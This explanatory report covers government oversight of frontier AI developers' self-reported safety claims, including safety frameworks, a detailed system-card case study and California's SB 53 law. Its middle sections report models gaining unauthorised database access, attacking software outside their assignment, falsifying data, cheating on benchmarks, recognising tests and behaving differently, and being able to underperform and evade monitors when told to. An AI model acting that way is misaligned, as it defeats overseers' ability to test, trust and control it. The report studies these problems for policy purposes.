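# How governments oversee frontier AI developers that report on their own safety

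## Why regulators depend on what AI companies tell them

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These models are general-purpose, so a single model can write software, summarise scientific papers and answer questions about chemistry, and other firms can build their own services on it. Governments have started to oversee these developers because the same skills can help someone mount a cyberattack or plan a biological weapon, and because a model that works with little human supervision can do damage through its own errors. Most of the evidence about these dangers comes from the developers, who run the tests, choose which results to publish and write the account that regulators read. Self-reported safety refers to claims about a model's risks and safeguards that rest on the developer's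 own tests and description of them.

Frontier developers are not a sharply defined group. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as "frontier" when its performance is no more than a year behind the best in existence. Laws need a criterion that is easier to measure, and some use a compute threshold, which is based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train the model. A company whose training run crosses the threshold takes on extra duties, whatever the model can do. This measure is crude and is becoming cruder as training accounts for less of what makes models better. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, points out that developers now also improve their models by letting them compute for longer while they answer. A count of training operations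 does not capture that gain.

### What developers publish

A developer's safety framework sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches them. Most frameworks are built around these if-then commitments. In version 2 of OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs additional safeguards and security controls. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI commits to halting further development until its protections meet a stricter standard. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

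A company releases a system card with a specific model. The card describes how the company trained and tested the model, what the tests found, and the model's limitations and safeguards.

The tests that matter most here are dangerous-capability tests. Testers start from a harm they fear, such as an attack on a power grid, and ask which steps an attacker would need help with. They write tasks that stand in for those steps, such as answering exam questions about pathogens or finding and exploiting a hidden flaw in a program, and have the model attempt them. Experts may also try to get harmful help from the model by any means they can think of, a practice called red-teaming. The company then compares the results with the threshold in its framework, but it is often unclear whether the model has crossed it. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could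 not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

At each of those steps, the company chooses something: which harm to test for, which tasks to use, how much effort to put into the attempt, or where to set the threshold. An outsider who reads only the result has to trust those choices.

### Information, expertise and authority

A regulator that wants to check a company's safety claims rather than trust them may lack information, expertise or authority. It lacks information if it cannot see the model, the tests or the company's internal deployment (the use of a model inside the company, before or without public release). It lacks expertise if it cannot judge what it sees, and authority if it cannot compel an answer or a change. Any one of these gaps is enough to stop oversight, though people tend to group them together as "weak regulation".

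Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. The developer reports in the system card that the model could not do so in the test.

Suppose a regulator employs virologists and has the power to halt a model's release, but its only information is the company's model card. It does not know that the company ran the test on an earlier version, or that the company's engineers already use a stronger one. The virologists therefore have nothing to examine, and nobody considers halting the release.

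Regulators depend on companies when they lack the expertise to interpret test results. A company may hand over every transcript, and the law may allow the regulator to order a new test. But if nobody on the regulator's staff can tell whether the model failed because it lacked the knowledge or because the testers prompted it poorly, the regulator has no grounds to contest the result, so it accepts it.

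A government may lack the authority to make a company redo a flawed safety test. Suppose a government institute reads the transcripts of a test, and its virologists notice that the questions were clumsy. They ask the company to repeat the test before releasing the model, but they can't require it to, and the company releases the model on schedule without repeating the test.

Developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests, but much of this information never leaves the company. Economists call this an information asymmetry. Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell, so the public product is a poor guide to what the company can do. A university or ministry can't simply rebuild a model to check it, because training a leading system costs hundreds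 of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020.

Developers should not publish everything about their safety work, because some of it would reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential and conclude that somebody independent must see them in private. They also note that companies in other industries have a poor record of checking their own work. AI developers have an incentive to test too little, because one that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on third parties.

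However, more access does not always make an AI system easier to assess. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six cases of AI governance, from sentencing software used by US courts to the voluntary promises of frontier developers. The sentencing program, COMPAS, estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. It is opaque because its vendor treats the method as a trade secret, and anyone with statistical training could assess it if the vendor disclosed the method. Frontier models are harder to assess because recent ones can detect that they are being tested and behave differently, and Rost argues that full access to the model and its training logs does not solve this. The comparison relies on one person's scoring of six cases, and Rost concedes that it cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions. The claim that models can detect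 tests has better support. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that researchers often cannot trace why a model produced a given output.

A government can close part of the expertise gap by hiring experts, though this carries some risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The rest of the gap exists because the science is incomplete, and developers lack that knowledge too.

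At the start of 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's own decision that a risk is acceptable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, has the information, expertise and authority to oversee AI medical devices. It sees evidence about a device before it reaches the market, employs reviewers who can assess that evidence, and can order a recall or withdraw authorisation. Rost rates its accountability "strong". But these devices are much simpler than frontier AI systems. Most are narrow programs, three quarters are in radiology, and by early 2025 none of the more than 1,250 the FDA had authorised was generative.

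### The dilemma of timing

A government trying to close these gaps must also decide when to act. If it makes rules early, it will have little evidence to go on, and it may write into law a testing practice that turns out to measure very little, or burden useful work without making anyone safer. If it waits, it will know more, but it will have learned some of that from the harm itself, and the technology may have outgrown the rule by the time it passes. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". They argue that it arises because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and a major law usually takes years. The danger of waiting is no longer hypothetical. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites models that gained unauthorised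 access to outside databases.

The problem is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the classic account of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his argument that while a technology is young and society could still steer it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" because people have come to rely on the technology. Suppliers, customers and employees have adjusted to it and have reasons to resist change. Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, by keeping several technical options open, not depending on any one of them, and continuing to look for mistakes.

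The "pacing problem" is that law changes more slowly than technology. Marchant's chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) argues that technology is accelerating while legislatures are gridlocked, regulators are set in their ways and courts are slow. As a result, obsolete rules govern some problems, and others get no meaningful oversight. The book containing the chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), gives an example from air pollution law. The US Congress tied a set of requirements to the existing ozone standard and made no allowance for a new one, although the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to keep revising that standard. A compute threshold can become outdated in much the same way. Marchant's suggested remedies include sunset clauses, compulsory reviews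 and rules that state principles instead of detailed prescriptions.

A parliament able to pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but in a technology's early years it would still not know what to put in the law. Collingridge's dilemma therefore involves more than the pacing problem, though the Technology Liberation Front blog post *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the dilemma as in a sense a restatement of it.

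Neither idea shows that oversight must fail. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes cases in which governments managed risks well enough. Governments regulated car exhaust only after millions of polluting cars were on the roads, but regulation caught up because the chemistry of the pollutants was familiar, even where the engines were new. Failures in nuclear power and civil aviation were less predictable, but engineers could build in layers of backup, and a limited number of competent operators ran the systems. The article finds risks hardest to manage when the cause of harm is newly discovered, when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined capability.

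General-purpose AI fits that last description closely. It shares one advantage with nuclear power: few organisations can afford to work at the frontier, so a regulator knows whom to ask. That advantage shrinks once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Catching up late also works only if the damage done in the meantime is reversible, as the article acknowledges for pollution.

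Frontier AI also differs from Collingridge's account in that some of the knowledge he expected to be missing early on already exists, in the developers' test logs and internal incident records. A duty to disclose can therefore give a government some of the evidence it would otherwise have to wait for, though only what the developers have found out themselves. It also commits the government to much less than a rule about how to build or release a model would. California's frontier AI law, known as SB 53, rests on this reasoning, which Singer and colleagues sum up as "trust but verify".

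### From pledges to enforcement

Governments went from relying on developers' promises to imposing legal duties in about three years. In 2023, several developers voluntarily began to publish safety frameworks, and governments held their first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers signed a voluntary commitment to publish frameworks. The European Union's AI Act entered into force the same year. In 2025, the EU published a code of practice to help companies comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and California passed SB 53. The European Commission's enforcement powers under the Act start on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's briefing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

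Governments now have, or are considering, seven main ways to learn about a developer and act on what they learn. The table lists them roughly in order of how much they rely on what the company says, starting with the most reliant.

| Channel | What still comes from the company | What limits the company's control |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | The tests, the results and the description of both | Public criticism |
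| Binding safety plans | The plan, and the account of how well the company follows it | A legal duty to keep to the plan |
| Incident reports | The first account of the event, and often the judgement that it is worth reporting | Victims, outside researchers and whistleblowers, who may tell a different story |
| Legal demands for information | The documents and answers | The authority chooses the questions and may be able to punish a false reply |
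| Government tests | The model, and the assurance that it is the version in use | Government staff choose and run the tests |
| Third-party audits | Access to systems, records and employees | An outside body checks claims against non-public information |
| Approval before release | The application and much of the evidence in it | The company cannot release the model until the authority agrees |

Audits could go almost anywhere in the lower half of the table. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, from one where the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides to one where the auditor could rule out any deception that matters. They judge the top two levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now, so an auditor in 2026 may well have to take more on trust than a government tester does. Approval is in the last row because it gives the state the most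 authority. But if officials read only what the company has filed, they have no independent way of knowing whether they should refuse a release.

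## What companies report about safety and how well it holds up

Developers tell the public about the dangers of their models mainly by publishing promises in safety frameworks and results in system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September with the most capable model the company had released widely. It is long and in places candid, and it includes findings from several outside testers, so it shows self-reporting close to its best.

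### One claim from test to publication

OpenAI rates Astra's biological skills as "High" but not "Critical". Under its framework, a High model can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, while a Critical model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

OpenAI chose the tests for both levels. For High, it ran four sets of questions about laboratory work and based the pass marks on human experts' scores. On 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set the pass mark at 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of experts, and Astra scored 55.78%. Astra passed three of the four tests.

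One of those passes depended on OpenAI's choice of a scoring rule that made its own model look more dangerous. Astra refuses some dangerous questions, and OpenAI counts each refusal as correct so that safety training does not hide what the model knows. On a 60-question set about hands-on laboratory knowledge, the rule raised Astra's score from 63.33% to 90%, above the 80% pass mark.

The tests for Critical have a weaker basis. OpenAI is retiring two of its three earlier tests and has added three that use unpublished laboratory data, so that the model cannot have seen the answers in training. It describes the pass marks as preliminary. It set them through internal discussion and advice from outside experts, 14 of whom it surveyed about the new tests. Astra scored below the pass mark on all four tests. It came closest on predicting which variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble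 properly, scoring 0.528 against a pass mark of 0.600. If OpenAI had set that mark at 0.5, both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have passed.

OpenAI also wrote the account of the results. Its Safety Advisory Group and leadership judged the model's safeguards sufficient based on an internal report, and the public has a shorter summary. After the launch, the company added a warning to the card on 9 September that a lack of observed failures does not show the model is reliable, and on 22 September it corrected health scores from a misconfigured test. It logged both changes.

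SecureBio could check some of OpenAI's results because OpenAI gave it access before release. SecureBio ran its own virology test and got 57.8%, which is close to OpenAI's figure, although SecureBio excludes refused questions. This supports the High rating. SecureBio's other tests differed from the four used for the "not Critical" finding, and readers cannot repeat those four because the data is unpublished. OpenAI has a good reason to keep the data private, since later models could learn the answers if it were published.

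### What outside testers confirmed

OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached. A model can qualify by, for instance, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The most direct evidence came from OpenAI's own experts, who gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, then offered no ideas. Astra broke into a web browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release.

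Irregular, a security company, tested Astra separately and found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular did not see Astra successfully attack a fully hardened target. OpenAI does not name the products its experts attacked, because the flaws may still be unpatched, so outsiders can't tell why its results differ from Irregular's. A company has little obvious reason to exaggerate a danger, which makes the rating easier to believe. But OpenAI also offers Astra's cyber skills to vetted security teams, and a high rating makes Astra more attractive to them.

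The claim that Astra is "better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning more likely to stay within what its users and developers intend, has mixed support. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with each model, and an automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that in some of its simulations Astra attacked outside software projects that were not part of its assignment.

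Apollo had three days for this work. Short testing periods have drawn complaints before. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of an earlier Anthropic system card by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who welcomed the company's use of external testers but objected that they had no time for meaningful tests. The review also quotes another critic, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who described Anthropic as "marking their own homework".

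### When a model recognises a test

Apollo also discounted its own result because Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This happened in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, the testers will measure a rate of 5%. If it recognises all of them, they will measure zero, and running more tests will not distinguish the model from one that never misbehaves.

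OpenAI tried to allow for this in its replay of coding tasks by excluding cases in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This correction works only if models write down what they notice. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's admission, in a second part of *Claude Opus 4.6*, that its model could often tell tests from real use "even when this awareness is not verbalized", so counting only the cases in which a model mentions a test gives a minimum for how often it notices one.

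The same problem makes bad results less informative too. The UK institute noted that if Astra attacks outside targets only when it correctly concludes that they are simulated, the attacks are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. Capability tests have a related weakness, since a low score means little if the model held back. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected. That finding comes largely from experiments in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so it shows that Astra can do this but not whether it would do so unprompted.

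### What silence reveals

Regulators also have to interpret what a company leaves out. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that buyers can infer unfavorable information from a seller's silence if the seller is able to prove what it says.

Suppose five developers have models with true safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost, but the regulator knows only the range. If all five stay silent, the regulator assumes that each has the average score, 50. The developers with 90 and 70 do better by publishing, so they publish. The average of the other three is now 30, which gives the developer with 50 a reason to publish. That leaves 30 and 10, with an average of 20, so the developer with 30 publishes as well. Only the developer with 10 is still silent, and the regulator can infer from its silence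 that its score is the lowest. Economists call this process unravelling.

If nobody can check the scores, all five developers will claim 90. A regulator that understands this will ignore the claims and go back to assuming 50 for everyone, so the safest company can't distinguish itself from the most dangerous one, even if its assurance is sincere.

Unravelling also requires the regulator to know that the company has a result to hide, as the economist Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985. Suppose there are ten developers, of which five never ran the test and the other five have the scores above. The untested ones would average 50. If the developers that scored 30 and 10 also stay silent, the seven silent companies average about 41, so both are better off saying nothing. This problem is common in frontier AI, because outsiders seldom know which tests a company ran. Requiring every developer to run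 a given test would remove the excuse of not having run it.

The claims about Astra fall on different sides of the line between provable and unprovable.

| Claim about GPT-6 Astra | Outside evidence | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| It outscores most experts on virology questions | SecureBio ran its own test and got a similar score | Yes |
| It resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files better than its predecessor | Gray Swan, a testing company, estimated that attacks succeed 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts, against 27.0% before | Yes, and others can repeat such attacks on the released model |
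| It is "Critical" in cybersecurity | Irregular found a large gain but no success on fully hardened targets | In part |
| It is better aligned than its predecessor | Apollo and the UK institute had mixed findings and warned about evaluation awareness | Only weakly |
| It is not "Critical" in biology | SecureBio ran different tests | Hardly at all |
| Its safeguards are sufficient for release | Four red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity | No, since the full report is internal |

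The claims that matter most for a decision to release a model are the hardest to check. Some assurances aren't expressed in any unit of measurement. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, the company says it had assessed another of its models, Claude Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk", but readers have no scale for interpreting "very low".

Release makes some claims easier to test. Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, which it says it funds itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that a later version of Astra cheated to get a good score at a rate of 0.8%, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Before the tracker, a buyer comparing the two would have relied mostly on the companies' own figures. Gray Swan also works with the developers it tests, including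 OpenAI on the Astra card, so its independence is limited.

### How outsiders grade the companies

Several groups have tried to compare companies by scoring their promises and disclosures. The promises began in July 2023, when seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined in September. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect them from theft and report publicly on their limits. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that the first round covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the time. Those commitments therefore did not apply to products the companies were already selling.

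The researchers turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring sheet and applied it to what 16 companies had disclosed, including Apple, which signed in 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of protection. A company that scored zero may still have excellent security and keep the details private to avoid helping thieves.

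At the Seoul summit, companies promised frameworks that would define the risks they considered intolerable, and agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the resulting frameworks of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria, taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall lies in things that no developer had written down. Few frameworks specified the capability level at which the company would pause. The study grades only the text of the frameworks, and a company with a vague framework may still run a careful laboratory, but a regulator needs precise text to hold the company to its framework.

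The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies reveal about building and distributing their models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall overstates the change in transparency because the researchers rewrote the indicators for this edition and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges the new criteria but also cites large drops by individual companies, including Meta, which fell from 60 to 31.

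A company can be transparent without its models being safe. IBM scored 95 on Stanford CRFM's transparency index, but a government can't tell from that score whether a model can help make a weapon. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* finds that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses are far more open than the other nine, especially about the resources that go into a model, possibly because business customers ask more questions.

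The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest grading. For its July edition, independent experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, so its choice of indicators reflects its own view of what matters. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top scores, on a scale where an A is worth 4, as 2.66 for Anthropic (C+), 2.28 for OpenAI (C) and 2.01 for Google DeepMind (C). Three companies failed, and the Future of Life Institute notes that each is from a different region: xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe.

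Companies did best on sharing information, where the top grade was B+. They did worst on "existential safety", which covers preparations for AI that could escape human control. Six of the nine got an F, and the highest grade was a D+. All eight companies in the previous edition also got Ds or Fs in this area, according to Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025).

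eWeek stresses that the grades do not certify how safely any model performs in use. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more without making its models any safer. Rewarding disclosure is reasonable, since a regulator cannot make use of good practices it doesn't know about, but the index cannot replace testing the models.

### Promises under competition

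In the same July edition, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all softened or removed earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Anthropic's change is the most striking because its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had been a model for the others since 2023. The original policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now publishes regular risk reports and roadmaps for its safety work instead.

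Anthropic gave several reasons for narrowing its pledge to pause. It had found it harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and no company could meet the most demanding requirements alone. It also argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the less careful ones will set the pace. This last argument has some merit, since a pause that only gives a rival the lead may not make anyone safer. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause. The old pledge was also most valuable to outsiders during a close race, and the new policy no longer applies it in that situation.

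A company can also follow an if-then commitment to the letter while deciding for itself both whether the condition has been met and whether its response is adequate. OpenAI determined that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its new protections were good enough to release the model anyway. It may have been right on both counts, but nobody outside the company had the power to overrule it.

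Companies have nonetheless paused without a binding promise to do so. OpenAI stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules until the teams complied. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that in November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for tighter regulation and cited their own recent decisions to halt the testing and release of models that fell short of their standards. Such a pause costs the company money, so it is better evidence of intent than a policy statement, but the company alone decides whether to make it.

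### The case for self-reporting

Developers know things about their models that an outside tester would need months to learn, and they can run tests that nobody else can. OpenAI measured Astra's research ability on 41 real faults from the company's own experiments, which had taken its researchers hours or days to fix. Its attack teams could read the model's private reasoning and the internal rules of its safeguards, which made weaknesses easier for them to find than for a customer. One part of the automated search for ways around the safeguards took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, which few regulators could pay for. A rule that pushed developers to test less themselves would lose evidence that nobody else can currently provide.

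Companies also publish some findings against their own interest. OpenAI made several such disclosures about Astra, none of which an outsider could have learned from the scores alone. It reported that Astra's reasoning was a poorer guide to misconduct than its predecessor's, although no law requires that measurement. It included the UK institute's account of malicious behaviour in its own card. It explained that a perfect score on one hacking benchmark was probably inflated, because the model had remembered an old flaw and used that one instead. It also reported that the name of a computer setting had given early versions of the model a hint about the answers in a biology test.

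These disclosures make the rest of the card more believable, but they depend on the company's willingness to keep making them. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency currently reflects how much each company chooses to value it, with little pressure from industry-wide incentives. A developer that publishes an embarrassing result invites criticism it could have avoided by never running the test. A critic in Mowshowitz's collection credits Anthropic with publishing detail that most companies would not, but warns that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight". A legal duty to publish a framework and follow it would at least stop the more open companies from being the only ones criticized for what they disclose.

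## State laws that hold companies to their own safety plans

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and the state can seek a fine if they do not. The Act leaves nearly all of the framework's content to the company. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

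### Regulation through the company's own plan

Legal scholars call this approach management-based regulation. The state requires a company to study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them, and penalises departures from the plan. Conventional safety rules instead specify which equipment a company must use or what result it must achieve.

Food safety is a familiar example. Under US rules, a meat-processing plant must identify where contamination could occur, set a limit for each point and record whether it stays within those limits. A plant that cooks beef patties might commit to heating each one to 71°C. Although the plant chose that temperature, an inspector can check whether the plant meets it by reading the temperature log and putting a thermometer in a patty.

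*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, is the standard analysis of when governments should require companies to write plans. If the companies in an industry are similar and the government knows which equipment works, it can require that equipment. If the government can measure the harm, such as the sulphur leaving a chimney, it can set a limit and let each company decide how to meet it. Coglianese and Lazer recommend requiring plans when companies differ too much for a single technical rule and the government cannot easily measure results. They warn that this is difficult for regulators, who have to judge plans even though people disagree about what good management is.

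Frontier AI clearly meets the condition that safety be hard to measure. Mass-casualty attacks are too rare to count, and test results are a poor substitute when models can recognise tests. It meets the condition that companies differ from one another less clearly, since there are few frontier developers and they train their models in broadly similar ways. But some sell access to their models while others publish the weights, and a single technical rule would quickly become outdated.

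Judging the plans is the hard part. A food inspector knows that cooking meat to 71°C kills the bacteria, but nobody has an equivalent number for a model's skill in virology. OpenAI described its own pass marks for GPT-6 Astra's most serious biology tests as preliminary. A meat plant also has a strong incentive to write a plan that works, because it loses customers if its meat makes them sick. AI developers have a weaker incentive when the people harmed aren't their customers.

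Some evidence suggests that requiring companies to plan changes what they do. In a 2007 study of about 31,000 US manufacturing plants, the economist Lori Bennear found that releases of toxic chemicals fell more at plants in the 14 states with planning requirements. Those plants also had to report their releases in pounds to a public inventory, so outsiders could see whether the plans were working, but frontier developers have no comparable figure to report.

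### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Act, which applies first to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about four months to do that many. The count includes any later training to improve the model, so a company that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations at first and another 2 × 10²⁵ on improvements exceeds the threshold.

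A "large frontier developer" also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Most of the duties apply only to these large developers.

The Act targets catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as the risk that a model could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, points out that the EU's code of practice also covers harmful manipulation.

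A large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection of model weights. The framework must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

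Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers only have to give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report, so a company that already publishes a good one has little to add. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full text for five years.

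Large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. The office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. The office also receives incident reports. The Act protects certain employees who report dangers.

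Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. This exemption does not extend to the duty to follow the framework, so a company that honestly misreads its own plan can still break the law.

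**Penalties.** Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The Act does not explain how to count violations, so a safeguard missing from three successive models might count as one violation or three. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is far less. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

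### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53 but takes effect a year later, on 1 January 2027. According to Kodama and Chen, it requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports. Developers must register with the state from November 2026, which California does not require. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises New York's banks and insurers, will oversee developers. The maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

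Illinois has followed the same pattern with SB 315. Singer and colleagues credit California's law with inspiring both states.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

California's legislature had passed a much tougher bill in 2024, SB 1047, by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill also required annual independent audits. When a violation caused harm, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model,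 and up to 30% for a repeat violation.

SB 1047 would have allowed a court to find a company's precautions inadequate even if the company had fully followed its own protocol. SB 53 requires the court to start from the company's own standard.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. Companies also could not have known in advance what a court would expect of them, because "reasonable care" had no settled meaning in frontier AI.

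Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The new law still selects models by the computing power used to train them, with the same 10²⁶ threshold, so it does not address his objection about size. The main change is that it requires much less of companies. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. Lobbying by the technology industry also weakened SB 53 before it passed, according to Winshell (2025) in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

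The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had commissioned at the time of the veto, came between the two bills. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then head of the Carnegie Endowment. The report drew on the history of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, where companies hid evidence of harm from the public. It recommended disclosure rules, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and independent assessment, and summed up the approach as "trust but verify". The state would trust companies to design their own precautions but would gain the means to check them.

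The month after the final report came out, Wiener rewrote SB 53 to incorporate its findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine confirms in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that the final law adopted key elements of the report.

The law does more to build trust than to verify companies' claims. A framework must describe how the company uses outside assessors, but the Act sets no minimum for their use. The Act also does not empower the Office of Emergency Services to demand the assessment behind a summary or to test a model itself. Singer and colleagues are sympathetic to the approach, but they regard SB 53 as a first step and want California to build a stronger system for evaluating models. One of them, Cuéllar, now works at Anthropic.

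### Vague plans and weaker plans

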